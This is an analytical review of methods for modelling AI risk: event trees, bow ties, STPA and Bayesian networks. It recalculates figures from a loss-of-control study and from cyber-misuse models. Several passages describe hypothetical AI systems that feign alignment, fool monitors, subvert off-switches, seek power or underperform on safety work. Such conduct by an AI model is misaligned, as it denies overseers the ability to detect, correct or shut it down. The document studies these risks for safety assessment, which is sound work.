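Companies now have a regulatory reason to choose a risk modelling method. Measure 3.3 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, under the European Union's AI Act, calls for providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define these. A company could therefore offer an event tree to meet the requirement, but the wording does not favour event trees over other methods.

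Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They list event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks among the possible structures for an AI risk model. (A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that point to it.) They report no consensus on which structure best suits each kind of risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results may be hard to compare.

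Many at the workshop thought the field would probably need several models. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear around that threshold. A company choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately shows how each safeguard interrupts the path to harm. An event tree seems better suited to the company's question because its forks can represent the safeguards directly.

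### Hazards that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main difficulty is identifying what could go wrong, before estimating any probabilities. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases, so they mostly need to find out how often a drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody has thought of some of the possible disasters, and analysts can't assign a probability to an event they can't describe.

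They propose making speculation systematic. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The teams would then repeat the process to identify events that nobody had imagined before. The United States already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

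The taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues offers another way to search for hazards, but they present the hazards in it as examples and expect assessors to add more. Neither approach can show that a list is complete. The WASH-1400 team had a physical argument for its list, because a large radioactive release required the fuel to melt. There is no comparable event that must occur before any serious harm from AI.

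The objection also applies to other methods, such as Bayesian networks, which leave out any hazard that the analysts have not considered. It undermines estimates of total risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the scenarios. The result is a lower bound only if the analysts have not overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included. A single tree can still be useful to someone who wants to know what would follow from one specific event, such as the theft of a model.

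### Feedback loops

An event tree runs in one direction, but some causes of AI risk may form feedback loops. If one company shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, a rival may do the same, which puts more pressure on the first company. Koessler and Schuett consider bow ties unsuitable for analysing this kind of competition because such diagrams leave out these interactions.

Analysts can unroll a loop by giving each round its own fork, but the tree grows quickly. Ten rounds with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 paths. Jackson and colleagues consider it feasible to include time and defenders' responses in a risk model, but say that this adds uncertainty and many more quantities to estimate. Standard Bayesian networks have the same problem because they cannot contain loops either.

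Analysts can sometimes replace a loop with its worst outcome. For boiling-water reactors in which the nuclear reaction might repeatedly stop and restart, the WASH-1400 team assumed that the core would melt. This works when people can agree on a worst outcome and the loop affects only one part of the tree. Competition between AI companies could change the quality of every safeguard at once, so it belongs among the conditions that all the branch probabilities depend on, which the diagram does not show.

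### Systems that adapt to their barriers

Unlike a broken pipe, an attacker looks for weak safeguards, and a capable AI system might too. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They warn that such systems can create paths to failure that standard event diagrams do not contain.

Defenders of event trees can answer part of this objection with conditional probabilities. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so the detector's record may overstate its chance of stopping the 101st attempt. An analyst can allow for this by testing the detector against people who are free to change their approach and using the result as the branch probability. The analyst will need to update that figure often, because both attackers and defenders change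 their methods.

Conditional probabilities do not help if the tree is missing a path. Koessler and Schuett imagine a researcher who, over many conversations with a model, secretly becomes convinced that it is conscious and gives it internet access to "liberate" it. A tree whose forks cover only an output filter, a monitor and an emergency shutdown has no branch for that researcher. An analyst who thinks of the branch can add it, but improving the estimates for the existing forks will not reveal that it is missing.

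Adaptation also makes pruning more dangerous. Nuclear analysts could drop many sequences with several separate failures because such coincidences are rare, but an attacker may try to cause those failures together. Before removing such a sequence from a tree for AI misuse, analysts would need a reason to think that nobody could produce the failures on purpose.

### STPA as an alternative

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers (people or machines) give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or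 too late. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act in these unsafe ways.

For example, an aircraft's wheel-speed signals may briefly drop to zero during a skid, which can leave both of the brake system's automatic controllers with wrong information about what the aircraft is doing. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow of emergency water because they thought the system was too full. An analyst using STPA would ask when stopping the water would be unsafe and what could lead a crew to do it.

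Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a large language model. An automated policy engine checks the model's outputs, and a human team monitors the model after release. In the unsafe control action, the engine approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure and the human override comes too late, so a malicious user could obtain step-by-step instructions for making a new pathogen. An event tree could represent the same case with one fork for the engine and another for the human team. STPA covers the connection between the two in more detail, including what information the team receives, how soon it arrives, and whether the team can still act on it.

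*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) argues that STPA suits AI better than older hazard analysis methods do. Its lead author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of the superintelligence trees. The older methods work well when components break and behaviour is mostly predictable, but AI systems can learn and may cause harm even when they operate exactly as their developers trained them to. The paper limits its own framework to a simple type of control system, so the framework does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or controllers that combine people and AI. The paper leaves open whether the framework could apply to a superintelligence.

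STPA also takes a lot of work. Koessler and Schuett only "encouraged" companies to use it, and advised them to start with bow tie analysis and save STPA for complex issues. STPA's inventors say it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques, but some risk specialists think it finds different causes rather than more of them.

STPA does not produce probabilities. That can be an advantage where any number would be a guess, since people tend to trust precise figures too much. But a company can't use an STPA alone to show that its risk is below a numerical limit, or to calculate how much a new safeguard would reduce it. Ranking causes by importance is also harder. An STPA of the pressurised-water reactor in WASH-1400 might have identified the two valves that dominated the risk of a large release, but it would have listed them in a long table of possible causes, with no estimate of how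 much they mattered.

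## What happens when AI scenarios are given probabilities?

### A bow tie for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimated a 12.8% chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. Its analysts drew a bow-tie diagram and assigned numbers to both sides. The top event is loss of human control over an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategies. Six threats lead to it, each with two or three barriers in the way.

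For each threat, the analysts multiplied the chance that it arises by the chance that every barrier on its path fails, then added the six results. They call this side of the diagram a fault tree, but each path works like one sequence in an event tree. The first two columns of numbers below come from the study's appendix, and the last two, which are not in the study, are recalculated from those inputs.

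| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance each barrier fails | Path total, barriers independent | Path total, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself ever faster | 15% | Containment 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.620% | 6.0% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, computing limits 40% | 1.980% | 7.2% |
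| AI only pretends to share its developers' goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.700% | 9.0% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.485% | 5.4% |
| AI subverts its off-switches | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare off-switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.184% | 5.6% |
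| People misuse an obedient AI | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.475% | 4.5% |
| **Total** | | | **12.4%** | **37.7%** |

The total of 12.4% is slightly below the published 12.8% because the study gives each input a range, and several of the ranges for threats extend further up than down.

The structure has some odd features. An AI that subverts its off-switches has defeated a barrier, so an event tree would show this as a fork on the other paths rather than a separate path. Misuse of an obedient AI accounts for a fifth of the total, although somebody still controls that AI. The analysts also treat the threats as mutually exclusive, yet the upper ends of the six probability ranges add up to 128%.

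The inputs come from books, reports and expert surveys, but often indirectly. For 15 of the model's 36 probabilities, including 11 of the 17 for preventive barriers, the appendix says there was no direct quote for the figure or the reasoning behind it. The 18% for power-seeking rests partly on a survey whose median answer was a 5% risk of extinction. The appendix says this "implies" about 18% but doesn't show how. The failure rate of alignment techniques is based partly on the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI, although his estimate describes a final catastrophe, not the performance of one barrier. The study cites its agreement with expert estimates as support, but this is weak evidence because such estimates also went into the model.

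### How much the independence assumption matters

The analysts state that they assumed the barriers fail independently and that this may underestimate the risk. The largest possible effect can be calculated from their inputs. The barriers on a path can't all fail more often than the most reliable one does, so the probability that they all fail is at most the smallest failure probability on the path. For the self-improving AI, that is 40%, which gives at most 15% × 40% = 6%. Doing this for every path gives a maximum total of 38%, three times the published result.

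That figure is an upper limit, not a better forecast. The same failure rates could also give a total of zero if, on each path, at least one barrier always worked when the others failed. But there are reasons to expect the true total to be higher than the original estimate. All three barriers against a deceptive AI have to work on the same AI, and one that can fool its monitors may also have learned to fake its way through training.

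The interval is narrow because of a second independence assumption, that the inputs vary independently of one another. A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with different inputs and records the spread of results. This one ran the model 1,000 times and drew each input on its own from its range, so high draws for some inputs mostly cancelled low draws for others. But an analyst who is too hopeful about one AI safeguard is probably too hopeful about several, and those errors do not cancel. The model even has three separate inputs for alignment techniques, so they can be strong on one path and weak on another in the same run.

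Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives 4%, and setting every input to the top gives 30%. The study's own sensitivity test varied only the six threat probabilities and produced results from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the 90% interval.

### What follows a loss of control

The right side of the bow tie has six consequences, with severity scores from 7 to 10 out of 10. They include economic breakdown, the collapse of infrastructure, and human disempowerment or extinction. In an event tree, every loss of control would finish in exactly one end state, so the conditional probabilities would add up to 1. Multiplying the study's failure probabilities for the barriers on this side gives

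0.225 + 0.275 + 0.225 + 0.39 + 0.2275 + 0.275 = 1.62

The six consequences therefore overlap, and no end state covers a loss of control that does little harm. If the consequences were independent, at least one would follow a loss of control about 85% of the time.

The study reports an expected severity of 1.85 and takes this to mean that mitigation works in most scenarios. It describes the score as conditional on loss of control. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control in the first place. Without that step, the same inputs give

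(0.225 × 8) + (0.275 × 7) + (0.225 × 8) + (0.39 × 9) + (0.2275 × 10) + (0.275 × 10) = 14.1

on a 10-point scale. A score above 10 is possible only because the sum counts overlapping outcomes separately. Multiplying 14.1 by 12.8% gives 1.8, close to the published score. The score is low largely because the model makes loss of control unlikely. It does not show that the consequences would be mild, and the average severity of the outcomes that do occur is 8.7 (14.1 ÷ 1.62). These sums, like the 85%, are recalculations that do not appear in the study.

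### Cyber-attack models tied to benchmarks

Estimates for cyber attacks can draw on more evidence, because people already carry out such attacks and some data exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from the risk without AI and then estimates how much AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Later papers often cite the second work as Barrett et al., after Steve Barrett of the research organisation SaferAI.

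Each model estimates yearly damage from four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The paper roughly estimates that ransomware attacks on small businesses, made without useful AI, cause about $102 million in damage a year. This figure comes from multiplying 10 groups by 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million in damage per success.

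The success rate is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage, as on one path through an event tree. Murray and colleagues asked for each probability given success at the previous stage, so they did not have to assume the stages were independent. The forks represent what the attacker achieves. The models have no separate barrier for an AI developer's safeguards and assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of. They also leave out new defences, partly because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

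To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test models on security puzzles and on real software flaws. They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For the small-business ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, one scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert.

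The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some experts widened their ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, while others hardly did.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total damage. The simulated experts also disagreed less with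 one another, but their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent experts because one model played all five roles.

The Monte Carlo simulation handled correlations between an expert's estimates better than the one in the loss-of-control study. Each run used a single expert's estimates for all the factors, so an expert who was pessimistic about one stage could remain pessimistic about the rest.

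With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. It would rise further if AI could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario. Expected damage appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original experts did, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

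### Two estimates of one success rate

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used some of these stage estimates in a proposal for common safety thresholds across AI companies. For an attack that takes over a company's network, they multiplied

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

Anterola and colleagues also had a direct test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. The model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, a rate of 0.60. They describe 0.084 and 0.60 as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

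If the true rate were 0.084, the chance of six or more successes in ten runs would be less than 1 in 10,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. There are several better explanations, and they probably combine.

The product may describe attackers without useful AI. Anterola and colleagues took the seven stage values from the small-business ransomware model, and at least three match its estimates for such attackers. Using the simulated experts' most likely values for late 2025 instead raises the product to about 0.15, and using their values for an AI that can solve every benchmark task raises it to about 0.19. Such an increase would reduce the gap to about threefold. These are rough recalculations, since multiplying most likely values does not give a proper average.

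The probability also depends on the AI model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, which is statistically compatible with a probability of 0.084, and Claude Opus 4.6 never completed it. An estimate could be reasonable for the AI of late 2025 but far too low for Mythos Preview a few months later.

The test also used only one network and a fixed way in, while the product of the seven stage probabilities describes ransomware attacks on a range of small businesses. Models did up to 59% better with ten times the computing budget. Some of that gain may come from the chance to retry failed steps. Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities of the two stages that were hardest in the test, but this only moved the product between about 0.05 and 0.12. For the product to reach 0.60, the stages would need to succeed about 93% of the time on average, compared with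 70% in their table.

Dependence between stages could also account for part of the gap. For example, an attack might have seven stages, each of which succeeds 90% of the time in the weaker half of networks and 50% of the time in the other half. Each stage then succeeds 70% of the time on average, and multiplying the seven averages gives 0.7⁷, or about 8%. But the true success rate is the average of 0.9⁷ and 0.5⁷, or about 24%. Attackers who get through the early stages are mostly in weak networks, so their chances at the later stages are better than average. An expert who thinks about each stage separately may not allow for this.

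Anterola and colleagues used 0.60 in their estimate of total damage. Replacing it with 0.084 would cut annual damage from sophisticated attacks on companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, but the total would fall only from $68 billion to about $52 billion. Most of the total comes from simpler, more common attacks, for which the team chose the inputs itself, so the team has good reason to call the dollar figures illustrative.

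### Capabilities that rise together

The same AI may help an attacker at every stage, so a more capable model can raise all the stage probabilities at once. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at writing malware and therefore probably also good at avoiding detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent. One reason is the amount of work, since five inputs form 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs form 45. The 36 probabilities in the loss-of-control study form 630 pairs.

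Barriers can share a weakness in the same way, particularly if AI helps to build them. Suppose a developer uses one AI model to build both a monitor and its tests, and the model's work on safety tasks is worse than it looks. The monitor could miss dangerous behaviour and the tests could fail to reveal the problem, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Forecasts without outcomes

Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened and that records of near misses are poor. Even the nuclear record rules out only the most optimistic estimates.

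Cyber models can draw on more evidence. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, that is a reason to review the model. But victims often conceal attacks, and estimates of losses vary widely. It is also becoming harder to measure the damage done without AI, because attackers now use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. A rise in reported damage could come from better AI, more attackers or better reporting.

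Developers can still test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI and compare their performance on a task with that of people without it. The result can replace an expert's guess for one stage. Researchers can also use simulated networks to test several stages together, which is worth doing given the gap between 0.084 and 0.60. Neither kind of test can establish how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage they will cause.

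Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. By July 2026 the best AI models solved about 93% of Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator because it no longer distinguished between the strongest models. A risk model based on Cybench would produce almost the same estimate for each new AI, however much more capable it was.

### The case for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI can deceive its overseers. Each of two monitors misses a dangerous action 90% of the time if the AI has this ability, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Overall, each monitor misses 22% of dangerous actions. Multiplying the two rates gives a 4.8% chance that both miss, but the network gives 16.4%, because the ability to deceive makes both monitors more likely to miss the same action.

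New evidence can also change the network's probabilities. If the first monitor misses a dangerous action and someone discovers the mistake, the chance that the AI can deceive its overseers rises from 20% to 82%. The chance that the second monitor also missed the action rises from 22% to 75%.

An event tree would give the same answers if the analyst put deception at the first fork, as WASH-1400 did with electric power. The network's advantage grows when several shared causes each affect different barriers. A tree has to repeat its later forks for every combination of causes, while a network needs only one node for each cause and an arrow to each barrier it affects.

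Murray and colleagues chose a Bayesian network for their cyber models partly for this flexibility. They had considered attack trees, which map the routes an attacker could take through a particular computer network, but found too little data at that level of detail. In their Bayesian network, benchmark scores influence the attack stages, the number of attackers and the damage, which captures some of the correlation that comes from AI capability. Because each stage can only succeed or fail, the model can't represent a partial success that makes a later stage harder.

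The number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly as networks become more realistic. If a barrier depends on ten yes-or-no variables, a full table of its failure probabilities has 1,024 entries. Experts would have to estimate most of them, and Murray and colleagues found that even their simpler scheme took weeks or months for one scenario. Jackson and colleagues warn that the added quantities can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them. In the example of the two monitors, the answer depends heavily on the 20% chance of deception, and nobody has a record from which to calculate it.
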